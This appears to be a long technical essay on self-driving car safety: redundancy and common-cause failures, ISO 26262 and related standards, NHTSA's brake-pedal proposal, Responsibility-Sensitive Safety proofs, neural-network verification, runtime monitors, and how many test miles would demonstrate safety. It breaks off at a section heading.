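In a Level 4 car, the computer that decides where to drive needs the same protection, since no human can take over. After a fault, the remaining equipment has to keep driving until the car reaches a minimal risk condition. Reaching that condition can itself be dangerous, as when a robotaxi hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over with the person underneath.

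### Backups that fail together

Duplicating a steering channel greatly reduces the risk of losing steering only if the two channels fail for different reasons. Suppose each channel has a one in 10,000 chance of failing in any hour. If the channels fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 100 million. Now suppose 1% of failures have a cause that disables both, such as water in a shared connector. These shared failures happen about once in a million hours, so the pair fails about 100 times as often as it would if all failures were independent. A third identical channel would hardly help, because the same causes would disable it too.

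In a common-cause failure, a single fault disables both a system and its backup. Engineers reduce these failures by separating the power supplies, running cables along different routes and using parts of different designs, but they can't always eliminate them. The federal brake test simulates a leak in either circuit but expressly excludes a structural failure of a housing that both circuits share. In effect, the driver relies on the housing being strong enough not to break.

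A common cause can also make a whole fleet fail. Koopman and Widen describe mass strandings of robotaxis. One drew particular attention because the reported cause was a mobile network overloaded by a concert, though the cars stopped on a street unconnected with the concert. Stopping may have been the safest choice for each car individually, but many cars stopping at once can block a road. Koopman and Widen ask what would happen if an earthquake cut off communications or the power to traffic signals.

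### How ISO 26262 grades hazards

ISO 26262, the vehicle electronics standard, turns these ideas into a procedure. Engineers list the ways in which a system could malfunction and the situations in which that would matter. They then score each combination on three scales:

- Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that people may well not survive.
- Exposure runs from E1, for situations that hardly ever arise, to E4, for those that make up more than a tenth of driving time.
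- Controllability runs from C1, where at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90% could.

A table in the standard converts the scores into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding. The level corresponds to the sum of the scores, so a total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For lower totals, the carmaker's ordinary quality control is enough.

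For example, a lane-keeping motor could suddenly turn the steering wheel on a motorway. The crash could kill (S3), motorway driving is common (E4) and few drivers would react in time (C3), so the hazard is at level D. If engineers weaken the motor until almost any driver can hold the wheel against it, controllability improves to C1 and the level falls to B.

The standard therefore requires less of the machine when the driver can correct a fault. Koopman and Widen call this potentially problematic for a car with nobody to control it. The obvious answer is to score every hazard in such a car as C3, which would put the lane-keeping motor back at level D. For driver assistance, the score depends on how well people actually supervise the system, which takes experiments to find out.

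The level determines how much work the engineers must do. At level D, they must show that random hardware failures will breach the safety requirement less than once in 100 million hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. Someone who drives 300 hours a year would need more than 300,000 years to drive that long. But a million such drivers cover 300 million hours in a year, so a fleet that barely met the target could expect about three of these failures annually. Because nobody can test a car for 100 million hours before launch, engineers calculate the rate from data on individual components and from the share of faults that the system detects and handles.

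This failure-rate target applies to hardware faults such as a dead chip or a cracked solder joint. Software doesn't wear out, and its mistakes are there from the day someone writes them. The standard sets no failure rate for software and instead requires working methods, such as reviews and tests, that become stricter as the safety level rises.

Engineers can also split a level D requirement between two independent channels, for example by building both to level B. One computer might calculate the steering angle, while another with its own sensor and power supply blocks any angle that would be dangerous at the car's current speed. The engineers must show that no common cause can make both channels fail. The hardware target of 10⁻⁸ still applies to the two channels together, so the split makes development easier but doesn't allow more hardware failures.

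The standard allows one channel to meet the full level D requirement while the other needs only ordinary quality control. This is attractive for learned software, because a neural network could do the driving while a simple conventional program checks it. This works well for a limit on steering angle, which the checker can calculate independently. But if the checker relies on the same neural network to detect pedestrians, it is no longer independent.

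### Why learned software is different

Doubling the cross-sectional area of a simple steel rod lets it carry about twice the load, but doubling the code in a program gives it more places for mistakes. Training a larger neural network on more recordings often improves its average performance, but nobody can say that this makes it twice as strong.

A more basic difficulty is that a neural network can pass a hard test and still fail one that looks easier to a human. One severe test of a rod covers all the milder ones, because a rod that holds 20 kilonewtons will also hold 10. But a network that recognises a pedestrian at 150 metres in the rain may miss another at 30 metres in sunshine because that person is carrying a ladder.

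Some safety margins carry over to cars. A car that needs half a second to react and 70 metres to brake from 100 km/h must detect an obstacle at least 84 metres away. If it can detect people at 168 metres, it has a safety factor of 2 on distance. That margin will help when the road is wet or the computer is slow, but not when the software never recognises the person.

Two computers running the same network protect a car against a broken chip, but they will make the same mistake if they receive the same picture. Writing the software twice gives only limited protection, because separately written versions can share mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had programmers separately write 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far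 more often than they would have if their mistakes had been independent. Two networks trained on similar recordings could also share blind spots. Adding a different kind of sensor, such as radar beside cameras, is more promising, although software still has to decide which sensor to rely on when they disagree.

A system can also misjudge a scene while every component works. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that was following a long bus with a pivot in the middle. The robotaxi detected both halves, but its tracking system tracked only the front half, and the robotaxi then hit the back half. A backup computer that takes over only after a fault signal would not have stepped in, because no component had failed.

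Software that takes spoken or written instructions can also make the mistake of obeying a dangerous one. A passenger might tell a car to reverse when someone is standing behind it, and the car might obey even though nothing in it is broken. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) applies the hazard analysis from ISO 26262 to SimLingo, a driving model that works from camera images and can follow instructions in ordinary language. The paper lists rejecting dangerous instructions as one of the system's functions, so obeying one counts as a malfunction. It then goes through nine situations, such as overtaking and changing lanes, to identify which instructions would be dangerous in each.

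The analysts also covered safe instructions, because a car that refuses every instruction would never reach its destination. This is a sensible way to bring the problem within the older method. However, the analysts have to think of the situations and instructions beforehand, and passengers can give instructions they didn't anticipate. The resulting safety case is also limited to driving in a simulator.

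### Standards for hazards without a fault

ISO 26262 addresses hazards caused by malfunctions. According to Koopman and Widen, it implicitly assumes that a system is safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. Three later documents deal with cases where that assumption fails.

ISO 21448 (2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise because the specification left something out or because the technology isn't good enough. Something in the surroundings, called a triggering condition, then sets off the dangerous behaviour. For the robotaxi behind the bus, the triggering condition was the pivot. Developers must search for such conditions, improve the system or restrict its use, and test again. They repeat this until the remaining risk, including the risk from dangerous scenarios they haven't discovered, is no longer unreasonable.

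Engineers can test for long buses once they know about them. Undiscovered scenarios are harder to deal with because nobody can count them directly. A developer can track how often testing finds new ones, but a low rate may only mean that the tests have become repetitive. Koopman and Widen point out that the standard still assumes developers can make the specification complete enough before deployment.

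ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a publicly available specification, applies the same thinking to AI components in road vehicles. Developers have to work out what the AI component must do for the whole vehicle to be safe, and then what its training and test data must contain. For a pedestrian detector, that might include enough pictures of wheelchair users at night. Developers must also analyse the component's errors, argue that the remaining ones are acceptable and monitor its performance after release.

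UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole vehicle. Its long lists of prompts, including many about unusual driving conditions, are meant to make hazards harder to overlook. It highly recommends adding up the risks from all the hazards. It also calls for an independent assessment, and for measurements during use that would reveal a false assumption in the safety case.

Federal law requires none of these four standards. ISO 26262 has a target for hardware, but none of the four sets a general limit on how often learned software may misjudge a scene, so a developer that follows them all must still decide how many such mistakes to accept.

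### Dropping the brake pedal

NHTSA's rules also start from the equipment. In its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), NHTSA acknowledged that its publications on automated driving had generally dealt with how existing standards apply to vehicles without manual controls. It has since reviewed 81 of its standards for this purpose, and in June 2026 it proposed changing the brake standard.

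The current federal brake standard requires a foot control for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. Under the proposal, cars designed never to have a human driver could leave these out. According to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), equipment on board would have to apply the brakes, so a manufacturer could not rely solely on commands from outside the car. The required stopping distances would stay the same, but in a car without a pedal, the measurement would start when the driving system sends its electronic command instead of when force reaches the pedal.

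The U.S. Department of Transportation says that the change would cut costs "without detriment to vehicle safety". One good reason to remove the pedal is that a passenger could press it by accident and interfere with the driving system. Another, according to Thubron's *Future robotaxis may not need brake pedals under new proposal*, is that it could give passengers the illusion of control. Morrison, NHTSA's head, told CNBC that requiring manual controls in a driverless car "doesn't make any sense" (Claims Journal, *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels*, 2026). A pedal in the front is also of little use as a backup when all the passengers sit in the back.

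But the pedal does two jobs in an ordinary car. In many cars it lets the driver brake by muscle power if the power assistance fails, and it lets a person brake when the driving software hasn't noticed a danger. The proposal keeps the stopping distances for failed brakes, which largely make up for losing the first job. They don't make up for losing the second, because the test measures only what happens after the software has decided to brake. If it decides two seconds late at 100 km/h, the car travels another 56 metres, which is most of the normal stopping distance. The test has never measured a human driver's reactions either, but human drivers need a licence.

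NHTSA accepts that its proposed brake standards for autonomous vehicles don't cover whether the driving system uses the brakes correctly. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the agency's statement that the proposal does not address whether the brakes are "actuated appropriately given a specific driving scenario". NHTSA's own announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, says the change ensures that the cars can physically stop "when commanded". The agency left their behaviour in traffic to driving standards that it has yet to propose.

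The proposal would require a brake warning light that everyone in the car can see, but the agency took no position on how passengers should be able to order the car to stop. For now, the agency would rely on its power to act against defects.

The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, whose members license drivers and register vehicles, objected to this in *Modernization of FMVSS No. 135 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026). It wants NHTSA to settle how a passenger's stop control would work with the automatic brakes before removing the manual brakes. It also wants manual controls for first responders, who may need to move or secure a car that has stopped working. The first responders' need is a stronger reason to keep some kind of manual brake than the passengers' needs, because a firefighter at a crash can't assume the software still works.

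The transport unions went further in Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 135 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), asking NHTSA to withdraw the proposal and first set minimum standards and tests that automated vehicles must pass before they operate on public roads. They cited the agency's letter of July 2026, which described automated cars driving into emergency scenes and failing to recognise flares and traffic cones. A car could make these errors and still meet every stopping distance in the brake standard.

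## What can be proved mathematically about driving software

NHTSA's proposed brake standard would measure how far a car travels after its software commands the brakes, but not whether the command comes in time. For a simple situation, such as one car following another, engineers can work out mathematically when the car behind must brake, and the answer covers every speed.

A formal proof starts from a model of the system, assumptions about its surroundings and a description of a bad outcome. It shows that the outcome can't happen as long as the model and assumptions hold. Suppose two roads cross and each has a light that can be red, amber or green. The lights have nine possible colour combinations, and a computer can check every change the controller can make and confirm that both lights are never green together. Watching the junction for a year couldn't establish this. But the proof doesn't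 cover a short circuit that lights a green lamp against the controller's command, unless the model includes short circuits.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known attempt to do this for driving is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver assistance and self-driving technology. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) concedes that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop its neighbours from hitting it. The goal of RSS is instead a car that never causes a crash. The model turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see, and avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another.

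For the first rule, they imagine the worst case. The front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car speeds up until its software responds, and then brakes only as hard as it can be sure of braking. The smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2c

where v is the rear car's speed, u the front car's speed, ρ the response time, a the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b the braking the rear car can count on, and c the hardest braking the front car may use. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

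Suppose both cars are doing 30 metres per second (67 mph), the response time is half a second, the rear car may accelerate at 3 m/s² and the front car may brake at 8 m/s².

| Part of the calculation | Rear car sure of 4 m/s² | Rear car sure of 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at 30 m/s during the response time | 15.0 m | 15.0 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating | 0.4 m | 0.4 m |
| Rear car's braking distance from 31.5 m/s | 124.0 m | 62.0 m |
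| Minus the front car's braking distance | −56.3 m | −56.3 m |
| Smallest safe gap | about 83 m | about 21 m |

The proof that this works for a whole journey takes one episode at a time. The rear car starts with a safe gap. If the gap becomes too short, the rear car must respond within ρ seconds and then brake at b or harder until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. The formula allows for the worst the front car may do in the meantime, so the cars can't touch. Once the gap is safe again, the same argument covers the next episode.

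A similar formula gives the safe sideways distance, and two cars can collide only if both distances are too short. In heavy traffic, the software works out a limit on its car's motion for each neighbour and obeys the strictest. This is possible because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose rules that never conflict. For example, the rules don't require a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind, since the car in front might also have to brake for traffic ahead. At a blind corner, the software may assume that hidden traffic isn't going unreasonably fast. The final theorem is that if every road user follows all the rules, nobody collides.

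*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of the lengthwise part of the model in KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. Mobileye adapted the model to driver assistance in *Vision Zero* (2019), again with guarantees that hold when everyone complies.

### Choosing the numbers

The proof is equally valid for a gap of 83 metres and a gap of 21. The two differ only in how hard the rear car is assumed to be able to brake, and that figure can't be derived mathematically. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that regulation should set the values. If a regulator assumed that the car in front could brake without limit, every car would have to treat the one ahead as if it were standing still, and normal traffic would be impossible.

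A safety factor applied to these numbers to allow for weak brakes can also cover other errors, just as it can in a steel bracket. Suppose a car can brake at 8 m/s² but its manufacturer applies a safety factor of 2 and counts on only 4. The car then keeps a gap of 83 metres. If the car ahead hits a fallen boulder and stops dead, which the formula doesn't allow for, the following car needs about 77 metres to stop in the worst case, so it stops nearly six metres short. With the 21-metre gap it would have kept without the safety factor, it would hit the car ahead at about 30 metres per second.

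The regulator would also have to specify which quantity the factor applies to. Doubling the 21-metre gap is enough if the rear car's braking falls from 8 m/s² to about 6, but not if it falls to 4. Larger gaps also reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. At this speed, a lane of five-metre cars carries about 4,100 an hour with 21-metre gaps and about 1,200 with 83-metre gaps.

The engineering society IEEE has standardised the kind of assumption that RSS depends on. IEEE 2846-2022 defines a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable behaviors of other road users" in given scenarios, according to the working group's page, IEEE's *WG*. An amendment that IEEE (2026) lists as published in May adds further scenarios and kinds of road user. A companion document, IEEE 3321, describes ways to find suitable values for the assumptions, but states that following it doesn't guarantee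 the safety of the overall system. A developer can therefore use the standard to check that it has considered factors such as how hard the car ahead might brake, and still choose a figure that is too low.

### When the assumptions fail

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined the following-distance rule in a project funded by Intel, Mobileye's owner. They found a case that the original proof doesn't cover, because the proof assumes that the front car's maximum braking is greater than the rear car's guaranteed braking. If the rear car brakes harder, it can hit the front car while both are slowing down, even though the formula predicts that it will stop behind the front car. For example, if both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and the front car brakes at 4 m/s² while the rear car brakes at 8 m/s², the original formula requires no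 gap, but the corrected one requires about 2.4 metres.

Road conditions matter far more. For two cars at 25 metres per second, Koopman and colleagues calculated following gaps from 1.4 to 727 metres, depending on how well each car can brake. The longest gap is for a car on ice behind one with excellent grip. Grip can differ this way on a single stretch of road if the front car brakes on cleared wheel tracks and the one behind brakes on ice slightly to the side. But keeping 727 metres back on a dry summer day would be impractical.

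One proposal is to divide the operational design domain into many small ones, such as flat dry motorway or icy hill, and prove the rule separately for the worst conditions in each. The car would switch between them as conditions change, for example before crossing a bridge in near-freezing weather. This keeps the gaps between cars practical and confines the uncertainty to whether the car has correctly identified the conditions it is in, so an undetected patch of ice can still cause a crash.

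The rule also needs correct distances and speeds. If the software never detects a pedestrian, it can't apply the rule to them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim that with independent sensing systems, developers could show a fatality rate of one per billion hours from about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. This requires the systems' failures to be unrelated. If each of two systems misses something important once in 30,000 hours, and the misses are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. A shared cause, such as low sun, would make joint failures far more common, as shared causes do in duplicated steering channels.

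### Not at fault and not hurt

Even when every measurement is right, RSS guarantees only that the car won't be to blame for a crash. In one example from the original paper, a pedestrian waits at a crossing with a red light while a car approaches on green. The car is allowed to keep its normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car hits the pedestrian and "is not responsible".

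At 50 km/h, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 19 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, the car hits them at about 29 km/h, even though it has obeyed the rule. A car that had slowed to 30 km/h on seeing someone at the kerb would also have obeyed the rule, and would have stopped with six metres to spare.

In another example, a car follows a second car that swerves at the last moment to avoid a third, which has stopped. The following car, which may have no room to swerve, hits the stopped car. RSS let the follower assume that the car ahead would keep a safe distance from anything in front of it, so the follower isn't responsible. The car that swerved wasn't in the collision, and the paper concludes that responsibility is unclear.

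Such assumptions are reasonable because, as Koopman and colleagues point out, traffic would never move if cars treated every parked vehicle as hiding a child about to run out. They propose that cars slow down when the danger becomes more likely, such as when a ball rolls into the street. But that requires an estimate of how likely a child is to follow the ball, which comes from data or judgment, not the proof.

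### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network trained on recordings may not follow the RSS driving rule, but researchers can try to prove something about the network itself. The usual method, bound propagation, starts with a range of values for each input instead of a single value. A program then calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's output, ending with a range for the steering angle. If every angle in that range is acceptable, so is the network's response to every image whose values fall within the input ranges.

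The calculated range may be too wide but never too narrow. Suppose two neurons always give the same output, somewhere between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a program that tracks only the separate ranges calculates a range from −1 to 1. In a large network this extra width builds up until the program can no longer confirm that a safe network is safe. Better methods give narrower ranges, but the amount of computation still grows with the size of the network.

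*Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) applied this to four networks that convert a camera image directly into a steering command in CARLA, a driving simulator. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 neurons. They controlled only the steering, at a constant 20 mph, and one of the two routes left out its junctions. The paper did not verify the larger networks, with about 107,000 neurons each, used to train these four.

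The researchers photographed the simulated road from the same positions in clear weather and again in fog, at night or in low sun, then blended each pair of images in every proportion. The program calculated how far the steering could drift across all the blends. The car had 67 centimetres to spare on each side of its lane, which they converted into a steering error of about 0.8 degrees lasting 1.85 seconds.

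On a simulated highway, the calculation matched the test drives in every case. On a second road, it did not certify one network in fog or at night, although that network had driven successfully in both conditions. The calculation had found a sequence, not included in any test drive, in which the fog or darkness changed from one position to the next so that the errors added up.

Another network, trained only in clear weather, left its lane in fog on every lap. It would have passed a check that used only full-strength fog images, where its error was 0.69 times the limit, but on a blend with 41% fog its error was 1.01 times the limit. Ghalan and colleagues take this as the explanation for the crashes, but it is incomplete because the laps used full-strength fog. They say the intermediate conditions need their own driving tests.

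The certificates also do not prove that the car stays in its lane. They limit only the average steering error over a whole lap, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The 1.85 seconds came from observing when simulated cars left the highway lane, not from a proof. One certified network used up its entire margin in the test drive. The result is promising but limited to steering in a simulator, and the researchers fairly describe the method as one part of a safety case, not a substitute for it.

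Commercial systems do much more than steer. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that plan a car's whole path from sensor data, including some that also use language, and lists runtime safety assurance as an open problem. Yu and colleagues' safety case for SimLingo, built from reusable patterns of argument, organises the evidence but doesn't prove anything about the network.

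### Monitors that check the planner

Engineers can also leave a network of any size unverified and check its plans while the car drives. In an arrangement called Simplex, the network plans a path, a simpler program called a runtime monitor checks it, and a backup controller takes over if the path fails the check. For following distance, the monitor would apply the RSS formula and the backup would brake. The engineers have to prove that the monitor rejects every path that breaks the rule, that it switches to the backup while the backup still has room to act, and that the backup follows the rule.

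How much such a monitor protects people depends on what it checks. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) describes a Simplex monitor for a driving model that uses language. The monitor compares the planned direction with the navigation command, so it can catch a left turn where the route goes right, but it doesn't check the distance to other vehicles. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) adds a guard based on explicit rules after a trained driving model, without changing the model.

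Some driving models write out their reasoning before they act, and the monitor in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) checks for plans that don't match that reasoning. False alarms were common, and some unsafe plans matched their reasoning perfectly. If a model doesn't detect a cyclist, for example, its reasoning can be consistent with a plan to drive through the space where the cyclist is.

Other monitors come with a statistical guarantee. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that is meant to miss unsafe paths no more often than a failure rate the user chooses. At a rate of 1%, it could let through 10 of every 1,000 unsafe paths. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) presents monitors that judge from camera images whether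 a car has kept to a rule over the recent past. They were as reliable as guaranteed on real driving data from Waymo. These guarantees come from calibrating the monitor on earlier examples, and they can fail when the car meets conditions unlike those examples.

A monitor must also be fast. One exact method, reachability analysis, takes a lot of computing because it calculates every position that a car could reach in the next few seconds. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2025) speeds this up by using a neural network to estimate those positions, with little loss of accuracy in the paper's tests. But if the estimate leaves out a position that the car can reach, the check may approve a path that ends in a crash. The guarantee holds only if someone can also prove a limit on the estimate's error.

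### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to AI in general. Each system would have a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't. A regulator could then set the permitted risk and challenge the developer's assumptions.

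For a car, the world model would cover the vehicle, the weather and the behaviour of other road users, with some parts learned from data. The specification would be a set of ranked rules about lawful driving and avoiding harm. Monitors would check that the car was still in the conditions the model describes. If it wasn't, a backup system would take over and keep to a smaller set of safety rules, because a moving car can't safely be switched off.

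The obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every method of ensuring safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. The model can include its own uncertainty, and it can allow for a range of human behaviour instead of predicting what a person will do. This is a good answer, but it brings back the trade-off in RSS, because a car that has to be safe for a wider range of behaviour must drive more cautiously.

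They also argue that if an AI can plan well enough to threaten humanity, an accurate world model must be possible. This argument doesn't help much with cars, which can kill someone through a single mistake without planning anything.

By their own formula, if the model is wrong with probability ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If a car makes ten decisions a second and the model is wrong once in a million steps, that minimum is only about 96.5% over an hour, or 36,000 steps. Most of the errors might be harmless, but the proof can't show that. ISO 26262 sets a rate of one in 100 million per hour for the most serious hardware failures. To meet that rate, the model could be wrong only about once in 3.6 trillion steps.

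Writing the specification is also hard, because nobody can define mathematically which patterns of pixels are a pedestrian. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead, for example that it must not hit anyone. This makes the goal easier to state, but a proof still has to account for how often the car fails to recognise a person. They also expected AI to do much of the work of writing proofs. AI systems now produce computer-checked proofs of new mathematics, but making sure that a theorem accurately describes real roads is harder.

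The forum post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* defends a narrower version, in which verified code running on a verified operating system core would make a neural network follow the RSS rules. It concedes that the proof depends on the world model and on other people's behaviour. It also treats sensor reliability as largely a solved engineering problem, apart from deliberate attacks. Engineers can measure how often cameras break, so this is reasonable for a camera that stops working. But a network can also fail to recognise a person in a clear picture from a working camera, and developers can estimate how often that happens only by testing the network on a great deal of driving.

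## How many miles would prove safety, and what a safety factor adds

The most direct way to measure how often a driving system fails is to let it drive and count the failures. Counting deaths takes a very long time, because even human drivers in the United States cause only about one death per 90 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far a test fleet would have to drive to prove safety. Schneier was still citing their work in the debate over robotaxis in December 2025.

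### The zero-death test

Suppose a fleet causes an average of r deaths per mile. Its chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − r, and its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, or very nearly e⁻ʳⁿ when r is small. To claim with confidence C that the rate is below r, the fleet has to drive so far without a death that a fleet with exactly that rate would have had only a 1 − C chance of doing the same. Solving e⁻ʳⁿ = 1 − C for n gives

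n = −ln(1 − C) / r

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the fleet has to drive about three times the average distance between deaths. Kalra and Paddock used the American rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and got 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

The 95% means that cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would fail the test 95% of the time. It is not the probability that the cars are safe. The formula assumes that the risk per mile stays the same, so the company can't change the software or move to easier roads halfway through the test.

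For 2025, NHTSA (2026) estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, down from 1.19 in 2024, which makes the required distance 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, or 303 million miles. But the rate tends to be low at the start of the year. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* gives 0.99 for the first quarter of 2014 and 1.17 for the last.

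The test distance also depends on which deaths are counted. For the first half of 2025, NHTSA (2025) estimated 1.06 deaths per 100 million miles, while the National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates* now gives 1.16. The council counts deaths up to a year after a crash and includes those off public roads, while NHTSA counts only deaths within 30 days of a crash on a public road. The test distance is 283 million miles using NHTSA's rate and 258 million using the council's.

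Americans together drive 275 million miles in about 45 minutes, so a large enough fleet could pass quickly. A reader of Schneier's blog called the distances laughably easy to reach. This may be right for a company with thousands of robotaxis in service, but it collects those miles after launch. When Waymo was giving 50,000 rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need about 20 years without a death to match the average human driver. Waymo has since grown much larger, but a new competitor would start from zero.

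### When the fleet has already killed someone

Any large fleet will eventually be involved in a death, and the company then has to estimate the fleet's death rate from the number of deaths so far. The standard deviation of such a count is roughly its square root. For 96 deaths that is about 10, which gives a 95% range of about 20% either side. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with the human death rate would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to be involved in that many deaths.

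Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes even more miles if the difference is small. If the cars are 20% safer, they would cause about 99 deaths over 11.3 billion miles, where human drivers would cause 124. The gap of 25 is two and a half times the usual random variation, which is enough for a test at 95% confidence to detect the improvement 80% of the time. After 5 billion miles, the test would miss the improvement half the time.

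The same formula gives about 51 billion miles for cars that are 10% safer, the level at which RAND's permissive policy would allow their sale. For cars that are 5% safer, it gives 215 billion miles, which would take the 100 test cars almost 10,000 years to drive.

Kalra and Paddock consider even these figures optimistic, because they treat the human death rate as known exactly. The rate is an estimate, and it changes from year to year. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A company that spent ten years collecting miles could therefore prove its cars safer than drivers were when it started, but not safer than current drivers.

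### The same problem in aviation

Aerospace engineers had already faced this problem with flight-control software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, so running one copy until its first failure would take more than a million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

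Engineers fix the bugs they find, so a program's final failure rate might be predictable from its rate of improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one of them, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

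Separately written versions of a program can share mistakes, and Butler and Finelli showed that testing may not reveal this. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it, and engineers who assumed independence would think the system is about a thousand times more reliable than it is. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a less demanding target or give up trying to prove reliability by experiment.

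Matching human drivers is a much less demanding target than Butler and Finelli's. At an average of 30 mph, the human death rate is about 3.3 deaths per 10 million hours. This is just inside the range they call moderate reliability, which runs from one failure per 1,000 hours to one per 10 million. A safety factor of 10 moves the target into the range they call ultrareliable.

### What a factor of 10 or 100 is for

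Koopman argues that a team designing an automated car should expect it to be about 100 times as safe as human drivers. He divides this into two factors of ten.

One reason for a safety factor is that the team may be wrong about its car. The simulations may omit something, or the cars may meet more dangerous conditions than planned. Koopman thinks such errors could easily use up a safety factor of ten, particularly while the technology is young and engineers are optimistic.

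The other should remain once the cars are on the road. It allows for a public that wants much more than a slight improvement, for the publicity each crash will receive, and for the chance that bad luck brings a death soon after launch. It also allows for lawsuits, since a court that finds a defect in the software may hold the company responsible for a whole fleet.

Koopman chose these round multiples by judgment. In mechanical engineering, a factor of about 2 is common where engineers understand the loads and materials well and can check it by breaking samples. Nobody can confirm by test driving that a new car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Koopman wants the team to aim that high so that the car is still much safer than a human driver after the team's mistakes come to light, but he doesn't demand a guarantee of 100.

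A regulator could instead demand proof of the full safety factor. The distance required without a death grows in proportion, so showing that a car is at least 10 times as safe as human drivers takes 2.75 billion miles, which the 100 test cars would need about 125 years to drive. Showing that it is at least 100 times as safe takes 27.5 billion miles, or about 1,250 years.

A car that really is 10 times safer than human drivers would probably fail the first of these tests. In 2.75 billion miles, it would cause three deaths on average, compared with 30 for human drivers, and would have only a 5% chance of causing none. A car has a good chance of passing a zero-death test only if it is much safer than the threshold. The following table shows this for a threshold at the human death rate, with a longer test that allows one death for comparison.

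| True safety of the car | Chance of passing with no deaths in 275 million miles | Chance of passing with at most one death in 435 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly at the threshold | 5% | 5% |
| 2 times as safe | 22% | 31% |
| 10 times as safe | 74% | 92% |
| 100 times as safe | 97% | 99.9% |

Any company that wants to be confident of passing the zero-death test therefore already needs a kind of safety factor. A good car is more likely to pass the longer test, but the company must choose that test beforehand. If it plans the zero-death test but switches to the longer one after a death, a car exactly at the threshold passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

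Counting deaths also gives more information than a pass or fail. If the car that is 10 times safer has the expected three deaths in 2.75 billion miles, it fails the test for a factor of 10, but its record still shows with 95% confidence that it is at least 3.9 times as safe as human drivers. A standard that required the company to report the safety multiple its data support would make better use of the miles.

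### Why the ISO 26262 target is not a death rate

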